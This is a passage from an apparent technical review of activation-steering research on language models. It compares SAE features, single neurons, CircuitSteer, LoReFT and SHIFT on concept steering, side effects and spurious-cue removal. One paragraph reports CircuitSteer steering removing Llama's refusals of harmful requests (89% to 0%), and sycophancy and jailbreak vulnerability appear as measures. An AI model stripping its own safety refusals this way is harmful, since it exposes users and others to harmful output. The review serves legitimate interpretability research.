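The simplest defence of the SAE features is that their labels were wrong. Neuronpedia's labels describe the texts that activate a feature, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they often name particular words and miss more abstract ideas. If a feature labelled "baseball" really responds to any mention of a score, steering with it may produce text that mentions scores but not baseball, which the judge will rate 0 for baseball.

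AxBench includes a partial test of this explanation. For each concept, it used the training examples to find the SAE feature that best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. These features detected concepts better than the ones Neuronpedia had labelled, with an average AUROC of 0.917 compared with 0.695, but their average steering score was slightly lower, at 0.157 compared with 0.165.

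*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) offers an explanation. It distinguishes input features, which respond to a pattern in the text the model is reading, from output features, which affect what the model writes. Labelling features by the texts that activate them and selecting them by how well they detect a concept both favour input features.

To tell them apart, they apply the logit lens to a feature's direction and take the 20 tokens with the highest scores. A feature's input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate it that are also on this list. For the output score, they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and turn the feature up strongly. They then find the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions for the next word, and calculate

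$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p,$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ is its probability and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is $P$ with the feature turned up minus $P$ without it. A token far down the ranking has a tiny probability anyway, so in practice the score is close to the increase in $p$. It takes one run of the model per feature and no examples of the concept.

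One feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of nearly zero. Turning it up moderately had no relevant effect, and turning it up a lot made the model write "school" over and over, as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81 for words such as "hair". At a suitable strength, it made the model continue a sentence with a fluent description of a girl's messy hair, but when it was turned up too far, the model only repeated "hair".

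Arad and colleagues measured input and output scores for 100 random features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Input scores tended to be high in the early layers, and output scores in the last third. Few features scored highly on both, and many in the middle layers scored low on both.

This fits the first-order formula from earlier. The texts that activate a feature depend on the SAE's encoder, while the effect of steering depends on $g\cdot d_f$, the dot product of the output's gradient and the feature's direction. The output score measures this effect on one short prompt, so choosing features by their output scores amounts to running a small steering trial on each. *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026), a preliminary note from Anthropic, likewise uses a feature's connections to later parts of the network to predict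 whether it will steer.

### How much the filter gains

Arad and colleagues first tested their filter by counting how often steered passages contained words from a feature's list of 20. Without filtering, the average was about 0.5 to 0.6 per passage. Keeping only features with output scores of at least 0.9 raised it to between 1.1 and 1.4, while discarding the same number at random made no significant difference. The filter also helped within the later layers alone, so it does more than pick features from later layers. But the output score and this test both depend on the same list of words, so some of the improvement is unsurprising.

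AxBench is a more independent test because the judge looks for the concept and not for particular tokens. The results below are for Gemma-2-9B.

| Steering method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, AxBench's original result | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE features, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
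| ReFT-r1, AxBench's original result | 0.630 | 0.401 |

Arad and colleagues describe the gain as two- to threefold, which is about right relative to the original AxBench scores. But their unfiltered features already scored much higher than those in AxBench. Relative to the unfiltered features, the strictest filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by only 1.2 at layer 31. Three quarters of the total improvement at layer 31 came before any filtering, so some other difference in procedure must have caused it. One possible cause is the steering strength, which the team scaled to the largest feature activation on the prompt.

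Another weakness of the comparison with ReFT-r1 is that the two scores cover different sets of concepts. Each AxBench concept is tied to one feature, so discarding a feature also discards its concept. The filtered SAE score is an average over the remaining concepts, while ReFT-r1's score covers all 500. The remaining concepts may be easier for every method, in which case ReFT-r1 might also score higher on them. The 0.470 at layer 31 therefore doesn't show that SAE directions beat learned ones there.

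The filter is still useful because researchers can use it to identify features that have promising labels but won't steer the model. But if no output feature matches the concept, they have to search another layer or dictionary, whereas training a vector requires only examples.

Even a well-chosen feature may represent only part of a concept, because SAEs often split one concept into several narrower features, such as one for baseball players and another for baseball scores. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that, across several methods and tasks, choosing the features most strongly correlated with a behaviour was not the best way to steer it. Features whose directions lay close to a trained probe's tended to steer about equally well, which suggests adding these neighbours to the selection. Using a probe to find them brings labelled data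 back into the method. Gradient descent is not limited by this splitting, because it can combine any number of features' directions in a single vector.

### Labels from Stack Exchange

Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) kept the SAEs but replaced the labels. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from law to cooking, whose users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they calculated the share of a post's tokens on which the feature was active. If the share was above a threshold $\tau$, they counted the feature as predicting the tag. They then scored every pair of feature and tag by

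$$\max_\tau\ \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + \kappa\,FP + FN}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}.$$

$TP$ is the number of tagged posts that the feature picks out, $FN$ the number it misses, and $FP$ the number of untagged posts it picks out by mistake. $\pi$ is the share of all posts that have the tag, and $\pi_0$ is a setting that controls how much mistakes count. After some tuning, Jørgensen and Hansen set it to 0.001. For a tag on 5% of posts, $\kappa$ is then about 53, so one false positive counts as much as 53 missed posts. This weighting favours features that are active through much of a post on their topic and on almost nothing else.

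Jørgensen and Hansen dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and features with output scores below 0.001, then kept the 50 best tag-feature pairs. They steered Gemma-2-9B with these features at layers 17 and 32 and scored the results with AxBench's ratings. On several forums, the features did about as well as LoRA had in AxBench (roughly 0.6 on this model), but prompting still did better. When they tried the method on Llama-3.1-8B with a different set of SAEs, they could not steer the model well.

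The judge may have underrated some features. It gave a concept score of 0 when a "Spain" feature made the model write a code comment in Spanish, and again when a "cavalry" feature turned a sentence about a chicken into one about a horse. In a small trial, Danish students scored somewhat more generously than the judge, but the results gave no clear evidence that the judge was biased against particular steering methods.

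### Where the old gap came from

Better labels explain only part of the large improvement on this model, from AxBench's 0.14–0.19 to about 0.6. The concept ratings are the clearest evidence that the labels helped. Prompting got the intended concept into replies much more successfully than features did with Neuronpedia's labels, but most of this difference disappeared with the new labels. Of the three ratings, only the concept rating depends on the label, so many of the old failures probably came from features that changed the output in ways their labels didn't describe.

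The choice of features accounts for another part. When Jørgensen and Hansen gave the features their pipeline had selected their original Neuronpedia labels back, those features still steered better than random ones, which new labels can't explain. The output score wasn't the main reason either, because removing it from the pipeline made only a modest difference.

Jørgensen and Hansen's pipeline also selected which concepts to test. It searched a dictionary of about 131,000 features per layer and kept the 50 best-matching pairs of features and tags. If "opera" had no good feature, it wasn't tested. Wu and colleagues had to find a feature for every concept on a fixed list. That may be why selecting features with labelled data made no difference to steering in their study, but apparently did in Jørgensen and Hansen's.

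Some of the gain probably came from easier concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on Neuronpedia's labels, and Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that the model may understand the simpler tags better. LoRA might have improved for the same reason, but they did not train it on the tags. They took its score from AxBench, where it had to learn Neuronpedia's concepts. Their result therefore compares SAE features on concepts chosen to suit those features with LoRA on a different and perhaps harder list.

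More careful tuning of the steering strength explains little of the improvement. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the strength separately for each feature. Wu and colleagues also chose it separately for each concept in AxBench, although Jørgensen and Hansen believed that AxBench had used one value throughout. Jørgensen and Hansen did tune more thoroughly, testing 20 strengths instead of 14 and using 15 instructions instead of 5 to choose between them. But when they scored 100 random features using the features' Neuronpedia labels, the results were close to AxBench's. The small effect of tuning also leaves it unclear why the unfiltered features of Arad and colleagues scored so much higher than AxBench's.

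We can't tell exactly how much each of these differences contributes to the gap without an experiment that changes them one at a time. The most informative next step would be to train ReFT-r1, RePS and LoRA on the Stack Exchange topics, and test them at the same layers and on the same instructions as the SAE features. For now, the evidence supports the narrower claim that a feature's direction can steer well when the dictionary happens to contain a clean feature for the concept. It doesn't show that the feature would match a learned vector for the same concept, and learned methods still do better on AxBench, where the concepts are chosen in advance.

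Jørgensen and Hansen don't recommend SAE features as a practical alternative to prompting, and describe steering with them as a controlled form of damage to the model. They find steering more useful for checking feature labels. In one of their examples, turning up a feature labelled "dinosaur" made the model suggest dinosaur names for a YouTube channel about graduate school, so the label is unlikely to be an accident of the dataset used to find it. A learned vector doesn't need this check because its training data determine what it is for, but researchers learn less from it about how the model organises its concepts.

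### Steering with single neurons

The most recent evidence for the direction claim, mentioned earlier, does not use a dictionary. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap, working in Anthropic's fellowship programme, reported that the output vectors of individual MLP neurons steer open-weight models about as well as trained methods. The model already adds a neuron's output vector in certain contexts, which is a small steering intervention, and a researcher can add the same vector in any context.

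Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons that suited the target behaviour, based on the passages that activate each neuron most, an automatic description of those passages, and the output of the J-lens, a tool for interpreting what a neuron's output vector contributes. This required no further training or labelled examples.

Neurons are often considered uninterpretable because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, argue that neurons should be interpreted by what they contribute to the output rather than by what activates them. One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B contributes the name "John" in prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. These contexts share nothing but the name, and an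 automatic description of what activates the neuron doesn't mention it. Choosing neurons by that description would miss this one, just as choosing SAE features by their activating texts would miss the feature for hair.

The sign of the same neuron's activation also matters for steering. The activation is negative when the neuron contributes "John", so the neuron adds the reverse of its output vector. Adding the vector itself would presumably push the model away from the name.

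Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' output vectors to other layers, the vectors kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Such a vector can be useful far from the neuron it came from, which would make it easier to choose the layer and the direction separately. The size of its effect may still vary, because the gradient changes from layer to layer.

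Matching some trained methods would support the claim that researchers can find good directions by reading a model's parts more than matching others would. Shone and Dunlap count SAEs, probes and steering vectors as trained tools because they all need a dictionary or labelled examples. In AxBench, the average scores of vectors from such tools ranged from 0.026 to 0.543. Matching ReFT-r1 or RePS would be strong evidence for the claim, but matching a probe would be a modest achievement.

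Not needing training examples is also a limited advantage, because a Claude agent that can recognise a suitable neuron can also recognise the target behaviour and could write examples of it, as GPT-4o-mini did for AxBench. Reading neurons or features has a clearer advantage when nobody can supply examples.

None of these experiments tests a whole circuit. SAE features and neurons may be parts of a circuit, but the researchers chose them individually, by what activates them or how they affect the output. They did not trace which earlier components activate a feature, or which later ones use it, and then intervene on that structure. A circuit for baseball might involve several features in several layers, some of which matter only in combination. The experiments therefore don't show whether intervening on such a group would work better than the single features that scored low on AxBench, or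 whether tracing the rest of the circuit would improve on the good results from single neurons.

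## Circuits across several layers, and the damage steering does

A single feature may be too small a part of a model to control sycophancy or toxicity, so it may help to steer several linked features at once. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara et al., 2026) linked SAE features from several layers into a circuit, steered with all of them, and compared the result with eight other methods. One of these was LoReFT, so the experiment is close to a direct comparison of circuit-based and learned steering. It is also relevant to the claim about side effects, because a method scored only if its text stayed reasonably fluent.

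### Linking features across layers

CircuitSteer needs texts that show a behaviour, such as toxic comments, and texts that don't. It has five steps:

1. Record which SAE features are active on each text at a few layers. The team used layers 6, 12, 18 and 24 of Gemma-2-2B and five layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.
2. Link a feature at one of these layers to a feature at the next if both have activations above 1.5 on the same text and their directions have a cosine similarity above 0.10.
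3. Score each link by how much more often it occurs with the behaviour than without it. A link that occurs in 40% of toxic texts and 10% of harmless ones scores 0.3.
4. Drop links that score 0.05 or less, and keep at most the 30 best.
5. At each layer $\ell$, average the directions of the features that still have a link, and add a multiple of the average to the residual stream.

If $F_\ell$ is the set of linked features at a layer and $d_{\ell,i}$ is the direction of feature $i$, the last step is

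$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|F_\ell|}\sum_{i\in F_\ell} d_{\ell,i}, \qquad h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \lambda v_\ell,$$

with the same $\lambda$ at every layer. A negative $\lambda$ suppresses the behaviour. No step uses gradient descent, although the method relies on SAEs that others had already trained.

The links are correlations, and Saadatinia and colleagues accept that firing together and pointing the same way only approximate a causal connection. A simpler explanation for many of the links is that both features detect the same content at different layers. Layers add to the residual stream, so whatever is there at layer 6 is still there at layer 12 unless a layer in between removes it. If an attention head turned one concept into another, the new direction would probably differ from the old one, so the alignment rule would discard the link. The method may therefore follow a concept through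 the network without capturing the computation that produces or uses it.

### Results in eight conditions

In both models, the team tried to reduce toxicity on two datasets, anger on a third and sycophantic answers to multiple-choice questions on a fourth. They measured the effect as the average fall in a score between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's toxicity rating. To measure damage, they divided the perplexity of the steered text by that of the unsteered text. They accepted a setting if this ratio was between 0.01 and 1.5 and the effect was at least 0.02. For each method, they reported the accepted setting with the largest effect.

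| Condition | CircuitSteer | Best other method | LoReFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, toxicity (RealToxicityPrompts) | 0.113 | 0.119 (ITI) | None acceptable |
| Gemma, toxicity (Jigsaw) | 0.072 | 0.027 (ITI) | None acceptable |
| Gemma, anger | 0.135 | 0.230 (ITI) | None acceptable |
| Gemma, sycophancy | 0.057 | None acceptable | None acceptable |
| Llama, toxicity (RealToxicityPrompts) | 0.128 | 0.125 (SAE-SSV) | None acceptable |
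| Llama, toxicity (Jigsaw) | 0.034 | 0.077 (ITI) | 0.035 |
| Llama, anger | 0.091 | 0.147 (RepE) | None acceptable |
| Llama, sycophancy | 0.156 | 0.356 (ITI) | None acceptable |

CircuitSteer was the only method with an acceptable setting in all eight conditions, but it had the largest effect in only three. Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which steers attention heads chosen by probes, had the largest effect in four. On Llama's sycophancy, ITI had more than twice the effect of CircuitSteer and hardly changed perplexity (a ratio of 1.03, against 1.37 for CircuitSteer).

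Some of these differences are too small to distinguish from noise. In Gemma on RealToxicityPrompts, the effect had a standard deviation of about 0.20 across prompts. With 50 prompts, the standard error is $0.20/\sqrt{50}\approx 0.028$, so a method with no effect could pass the 0.02 threshold about a quarter of the time at any one strength. CircuitSteer's own effect on Llama and Jigsaw was not significantly different from zero.

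### Was LoReFT a fair opponent?

CircuitSteer and LoReFT can be compared directly in only one condition, where they tie at 0.035 to 0.034 and CircuitSteer's effect might be zero. In the other seven conditions, LoReFT either damaged the text too much or had too little effect. Saadatinia and colleagues describe LoReFT's set-up only as rank 4 with 10 epochs of training. They don't give the learning rate, layers or token positions, all of which matter for LoReFT.

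Yang and colleagues got far better results from LoReFT in their October 2026 evaluation suite. They used the same rank but trained for 24 epochs and intervened at four layers, on the first five and last five tokens of the prompt. In instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B, this made replies express a chosen concept more strongly than prompting did, with little loss of fluency. Adding a concept is a different task from removing toxicity, so the result doesn't prove that LoReFT would have beaten CircuitSteer. But it makes poor settings a plausible reason for seven failures out of eight.

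Yang and colleagues also ran LoReFT only at the strength learned in training, as is normal, but chose CircuitSteer's strength from seven options. The test would have been fairer if they had scaled down LoReFT's edit until it met the perplexity limit.

SAE-SSV, which trains a steering vector within a small set of SAE features, was a better learned baseline. It had an acceptable setting in six conditions, and CircuitSteer had a larger effect in five of them. This result is stronger evidence for CircuitSteer than its lead over LoReFT, but SAE-SSV acted at only one layer.

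### Did the perplexity limit decide the result?

Perplexity only partly measures the damage steering does. It measures how predictable a text is, so it can rise when a fluent reply is unusual and fall when a reply repeats itself. The upper limit of 1.5 times the original perplexity is fairly strict, but the lower limit allows text a hundred times more predictable than normal. In several follow-up toxicity tests on Llama, CircuitSteer's perplexity was only 6% to 12% of the original and still counted as acceptable.

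The team chose the limits on separate data by comparing perplexity with a judge model's fluency ratings and then reading the outputs. They did not apply the same standard in a further experiment, where CircuitSteer cut Llama's refusals of harmful requests from 89% to 0%. They describe the result as coherent compliance, but median perplexity rose from 13.4 to 35.7, a ratio of about 2.7, which would have failed the main test. They also detected refusals by keywords, so a garbled reply would count as a success.

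The perplexity limit mattered most for difference-in-means vectors applied at CircuitSteer's own layers in Gemma. On toxicity, these vectors had about twice CircuitSteer's effect (0.232 against 0.113) within the limit. But they met the limit at only two of the seven strengths, while CircuitSteer met it at all seven. On sycophancy, the vectors exceeded the limit at every non-zero strength.

Saadatinia and colleagues take this as evidence that alignment matters more than the number of layers. The vectors' lengths could also explain it. Averaging several SAE directions that point only partly the same way gives a short vector, while a difference-in-means vector can be much longer. Unless the team rescaled them, $\lambda=-1$ could change the model's activations far more with the difference-in-means vector than with the SAE average. Trying strengths between −1 and 0 would show whether the simpler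 vectors have an acceptable setting.

A judge model's ratings of toxicity and fluency give CircuitSteer some independent support. The difference-in-means vectors reduced toxicity the most only where fluency dropped sharply, while CircuitSteer preserved more fluency. This comparison did not include LoReFT.

### Do the links matter?

The team removed or replaced parts of the method one at a time, at a fixed strength, to find out which were necessary. The table gives the effect wherever perplexity was acceptable, with toxicity measured on RealToxicityPrompts.

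| Version | Gemma, sycophancy | Gemma, toxicity | Llama, sycophancy | Llama, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.054 | 0.075 | 0.128 | 0.090 |
| No alignment rule | None | 0.088 | 0.093 | 0.073 |
| Only links between opposed directions | None | 0.046 | 0.043 | 0.024 |
| Random projection instead of the SAE | None | 0.062 | None | None |
| One layer only | None | 0.057 | 0.193 | 0.090 |

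Saadatinia and colleagues conclude that alignment is necessary, but only their sycophancy results on Gemma clearly support this. For toxicity on Gemma, dropping the alignment rule slightly increased the effect, and using random directions preserved most of it. On Llama, steering one layer worked as well as steering the full circuit for toxicity. For sycophancy, it worked clearly better and raised perplexity less.

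The result for Gemma's sycophancy is fragile. The effect survived two random re-splits of the original data, but when the team drew a new set of contrasting prompts from the same source, it fell from 0.070 to 0.014, below their own threshold. The toxicity result was more robust. When the team used ordinary web text for contrast, the old and new links overlapped by only 7%, yet most of the effect remained, falling from 0.167 to 0.118, so the reduction in toxicity does not depend on those particular links.

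These experiments test the recipe for building a steering vector. To test whether the links between features are causal, researchers would have to switch off the earlier feature in each pair and check whether the later one becomes less active. Without that test, CircuitSteer is evidence that features from several layers can steer a model together, but only weak evidence that they do so because they form a circuit.

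Strong steering lowered accuracy on MMLU by about 3 points in both models and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by about 2. The team calls this loss small but gave no such figures for the other methods, so the results do not show that steering through a circuit damages knowledge or reasoning less than a learned intervention with the same effect.

### One set of directions for finding and steering

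CircuitSteer finds its circuit from features that occur together. Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026), in *Circuit Fingerprints*, started from the answers instead. They ran each of two possible answers, such as "Paris" and "Rome", through the model on its own and took the difference between the final activations. If $u$ is this difference scaled to length one, the direct score of a component $c$ is

$$S_c = \Delta o_c\cdot u,$$

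where $\Delta o_c$ is the change in what the component adds to the residual stream between "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is". The formula resembles attribution patching, with the fixed direction $u$ in place of the gradient, so it needs no backward pass. A further calculation estimates how much each component matters through the later components that read its output.

The circuits were nearly as good as those found with gradients. Their CMD scores, where 0 is perfect, ranged from 0.01 to 0.13 across 11 combinations of model and task. Circuits from the version of attribution patching that averages gradients scored between 0.00 and 0.05.

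Saurez and colleagues then used similar directions to steer Llama-3.2-1B towards five emotions. They got the directions from instructions such as "Answer with joy", used them to pick 25 attention heads, and changed each head's output $x$ to

$$x - \lVert d_s\rVert\,(\hat d_s - \hat d_t),$$

where $d_s$ is the part that represents the current style, $d_t$ is the part for the desired emotion, and hats mark vectors of length one. The edit replaces one style with an equal amount of another.

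An emotion classifier recognised the intended emotion in 69.8% of steered replies, compared with 53.1% when the team put the instruction in the prompt instead. Steering beat prompting by 37 to 47 points on joy, sadness and surprise, but did somewhat worse on disgust and much worse on anger (24.5% against 55.1%).

The damage also varied by emotion. Average factual accuracy was almost the same for steered and prompted text, at 89.6% and 90.1%. But accuracy was 100% when the model was steered toward joy and only 78% when it was steered toward disgust. In some replies with negative emotions, the model garbled names, turning Albert Einstein into "Albert Sissoar". Checking only perplexity would have missed these errors, because steered text had a lower median perplexity than prompted text.

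The team takes the success of steering as confirmation that the directions reflect the model's real computation. The experiment does not establish this, since steering can work through a pathway the model does not normally use. The team also tested only one small model, chose the number of heads by performance, and did not try random heads or a trained vector. A larger model might follow the written instruction better, which would narrow the gap between steering and prompting.

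### Eleven measures of damage

Perplexity and factual accuracy are two of many things steering can harm. Yang and colleagues measured eleven, including fluency, relevance to the instruction, mathematics, social bias, vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and refusal of harmless requests. They expressed each change as a fraction of the measure's full range and took the average:

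$$\text{side effect} = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{x_j^{\text{before}} - x_j^{\text{after}}}{s_j},$$

where $x_j$ is the score on measure $j$ and $s_j$ is its range. For measures on which lower is better, such as bias, they reversed the sign. An average can hide a serious problem. A method that loses 55 points out of 100 on one measure and nothing on the others has a side-effect score of only 0.05.

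By this score, learned interventions generally did better than methods without optimisation, but no steering method beat prompting on both effect and damage. None of the 23 methods used a circuit of linked features, so the study is indirect evidence about CircuitSteer.

The results for the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B depend heavily on which kinds of damage are counted. The figures below come from English prompts for 50 concepts, and each rating runs from 0 to 2.

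| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.014 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.068 |
| LoReFT | 1.207 | 0.420 | 0.038 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.683 | 0.319 | 0.206 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.260 |
| SAE feature | 0.158 | 0.152 | 0.128 |

LoReFT has a much larger effect than the SAE feature and reduces fluency less. The SAE feature reduces relevance less, but mainly because it has so little effect. LoReFT's advantage over prompting also appears to come with little loss of fluency but a considerable loss of relevance.

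A-PSR, the strongest steering method in the table, is a learned intervention that acts at every layer. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, noticed that a prompt changes the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others. They trained an intervention to imitate these changes, using

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot h + b)\,z,$$

where $z$ is the steering vector and the middle term decides from the current activation how hard to push. In AxBench's combined score for concept, relevance and fluency, A-PSR beat prompting by 1.120 to 1.075 in Gemma-2-9B. On all eleven measures, it still had the larger effect but also did more damage, so neither method was better on both.

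Yang and colleagues tested whether this depended on giving the measures equal weight by drawing a million random sets of weights and checking how often some method beat prompting on both effect and damage. When every set of weights was equally likely, this happened in less than 0.2% of draws for either model. When the draws favoured weights concentrated on a few measures, it happened in about 11% for Gemma-2-2B and 8% for Gemma-2-9B. A user who cares about only one or two kinds of damage might therefore reasonably prefer steering. In Gemma-2-9B, refusal of harmless requests differed from the other measures, because methods that did well on it often did badly on the others.

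### Instructions, tools and agents

Steering can also cause side effects later in a task, which tests of single replies would miss. In *RealControlBench*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested steering on following instructions, using tools, solving mathematics problems, shortening the reasoning and recognising unsafe actions. They used three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Most of the steering methods derived a direction from contrasting activations, and for Gemma they also tried an SAE feature. No method performed best throughout.

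The largest gap was in following instructions. The team built each steering vector from questions with and without an instruction such as "Answer in lowercase", then tested whether the vector could replace the instruction. A reply counted only if it obeyed the instruction, made sense and answered the question. Prompting succeeded 90% to 96% of the time, while the best steering method in each model succeeded 28% to 39% of the time. Steering had an advantage in this comparison, because the team used the steering settings that scored highest on the test questions for each instruction.

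No steering method got a model to end its reply with the exact sentence "Hope this helps!" This constraint also revealed a weakness in choosing sites with probes, which can detect an instruction's wording without showing which heads carry it out. In Qwen3-8B, probes on 650 of 1,152 heads detected perfectly whether the prompt contained the instruction. ITI needed only 48 heads, so its choice among the 650 was arbitrary, and steering the chosen heads never worked.

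In a test of tool use, a model had to decide whether to call a tool, ask for missing information or explain that no suitable tool was available. Steering Qwen3-8B along the main direction of variation in its activations led to slightly more correct decisions than prompting did, 42.0% against 40.5%. But when the user then supplied the missing information or tool, the steered model completed the exchange only 16.3% of the time, compared with 24.5% for the prompted model.

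Steering succeeded slightly more often than prompting in longer conversations, but both rarely succeeded. In Qwen3-8B, the best steering method succeeded in 63 of 600 conversations, compared with 57 for prompting. In Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 7 and 6.

Steering did clearer damage when it was used to shorten reasoning. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with a probe's direction made reasoning 22.8% shorter but cut accuracy from 50.6% to 33.8%. Prompting shortened reasoning by a fairly similar amount, 29.6%, and left accuracy at 47.2%.

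Cai and colleagues did not test LoReFT, LoRA or any other steering vector trained to produce the desired output. Their results show how far directions read from activations fall short of prompting, but not whether learned ones would do better on the same tasks.

### How much damage to allow

Even with a single measure of damage, which method wins can depend on how much damage the comparison allows. Heyman and Vandeputte steered models towards three traits, including sycophancy, and had judge models rate the trait and the coherence of the replies out of 100. They first adjusted each method's strength until coherence was 80, then until it matched the coherence of prompted replies, which was higher. The table gives the trait scores for Qwen2.5-7B.

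| Method | Coherence of 80 | Same coherence as prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means vector, one layer | 74.8 | 34.8 |
| Trained intervention, one layer | 83.3 | 60.9 |
| Trained intervention, every layer (A-PSR) | 96.8 | 83.9 |
| Prompting | – | 71.6 |

At a coherence of 80, even the simple difference-in-means vector produces stronger trait expression than prompting. At the same coherence as prompting, it scores less than half as much, and the trained single-layer intervention also falls behind. Only the intervention at every layer still beats prompting. CircuitSteer's perplexity limit is likewise a choice about how much damage to allow. With a limit of 1.3 instead of 1.5, CircuitSteer would have needed a weaker setting for Gemma on RealToxicityPrompts and for Llama on sycophancy. For Gemma, the next reported setting has an effect of 0.075, down from 0.113, while ITI would have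 kept its effect of 0.119.

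## Removing an unwanted cue when no labels single it out

A learned intervention needs examples that separate wanted from unwanted behaviour, and sometimes none are available. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) studied an extreme case. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman. A classifier could score 100% on these data by recognising either gender or profession alone.

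In the best-known test of the missing-label claim, a team wanted a classifier to use profession. Their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), has a person look through the SAE features that influence the classifier and switch off the irrelevant ones.

### Why training can't choose between the cues

Fitting LoReFT or LoRA to these biographies would reward relying on gender as much as relying on profession. A difference-in-means vector has the same problem. The average nurse's biography differs from the average professor's in both gender and profession, so subtracting the vector would remove both.

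What a classifier learns from such data depends on details unrelated to the labels. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, repeated the experiment and found that classifiers built on the small model Pythia-70M relied mostly on gender, while those built on Gemma-2-2B relied mostly on profession. Training the Gemma classifiers on smaller batches of examples made them rely on the two more evenly.

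The usual remedies need group labels, which record both the class of each example and whether the misleading cue is present. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared methods for correcting classifiers that rely on such cues, and all but one needed these labels. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a way to find surface patterns in text and use them as group labels without human annotators. But here even perfect gender labels would add nothing, because they would be identical to the profession labels. The training data would have to include some male nurses or female professors for a classifier to learn which cue to ignore.

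### SHIFT step by step

Marks and colleagues trained linear classifiers on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, then applied SHIFT:

1. They estimated how much each SAE feature contributed to the classifier's answers on the training data. The features with the largest effects, and the connections between them, form what the team calls a sparse feature circuit. It contained 67 features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma.
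2. They read the passages that most strongly activated each feature and judged whether it was relevant to profession. They rejected 55 features in Pythia and 43 in Gemma, including some that promote words associated with women.
3. They set the rejected features to zero.
4. Optionally, they retrained the linear classifier on the same biased data, with those features still switched off.

The first step scores each feature using the path-averaged version of attribution patching, applied to the classifier's loss with zero as the replacement value. A positive score means the classifier does worse without the feature. Gender and profession both help on the training data, so the scores can't distinguish them, and the person has to judge which features relate to which. SHIFT switches off individual features and, unlike CircuitSteer, does not use the links between them to build the intervention.

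The team tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. In the table, gender accuracy is how often the classifier labeled men as professors and women as nurses. It should be close to 50%, because gender and profession are unrelated in the test data. The worst group is the one of these four with the lowest profession accuracy.

| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender | Gemma: worst group |
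|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% | 18.2% |
| Random features off | 61.8% | 87.5% | 24.4% | 67.3% | 82.3% | 18.0% |
| Concept-based baseline | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 90.2% | 50.1% | 86.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% | 92.9% |
| Oracle (trained on balanced data) | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 95.0% | 50.6% | 93.1% |

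The profession accuracy $P$ and gender accuracy $G$ also reveal how the classifier behaves when the cues conflict. Let $a$ be its profession accuracy on the half of the test set where gender and profession match as they did in training, and $c$ its accuracy on the other half. Then

$$P = \frac{a+c}{2}, \qquad G = \frac{a+(1-c)}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = P - G + \tfrac12.$$

For the untouched Pythia classifier, $c$ is only 24.5%, although $a$ is 99.3%. After SHIFT and retraining, $c$ rises to 91.1%.

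Retraining matters a lot in Gemma, where switching off the gender features also damaged profession recognition. Retraining can repair that damage without bringing the bias back because, with them off, profession is the main remaining signal that predicts the labels.

The concept-based baseline trains a classifier whose only inputs are how closely an activation matches each concept in a list. Since this method also involves training, it should be compared with retrained SHIFT, which did better in both models. Random features were a weaker control because most SAE features are inactive on any given text, so switching off 55 random ones changes very little. Random features with equally large effects on the classifier would have tested the human judgement better.

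Marks and colleagues did test it in another comparison. They used the balanced data to find the features that contributed most to recognising gender, then switched off the same number as the person had rejected. Without retraining, worst-group accuracy was 62.9% in Pythia and 56.7% in Gemma, compared with 76.0% and 50.0% for the human choice. A person reading features therefore did about as well as a selection that used the missing labels. Neurons worked much worse. The team could interpret almost none of them, and switching off neurons selected with the balanced data gave worst-group accuracies of only 41.5% and 5.6%.

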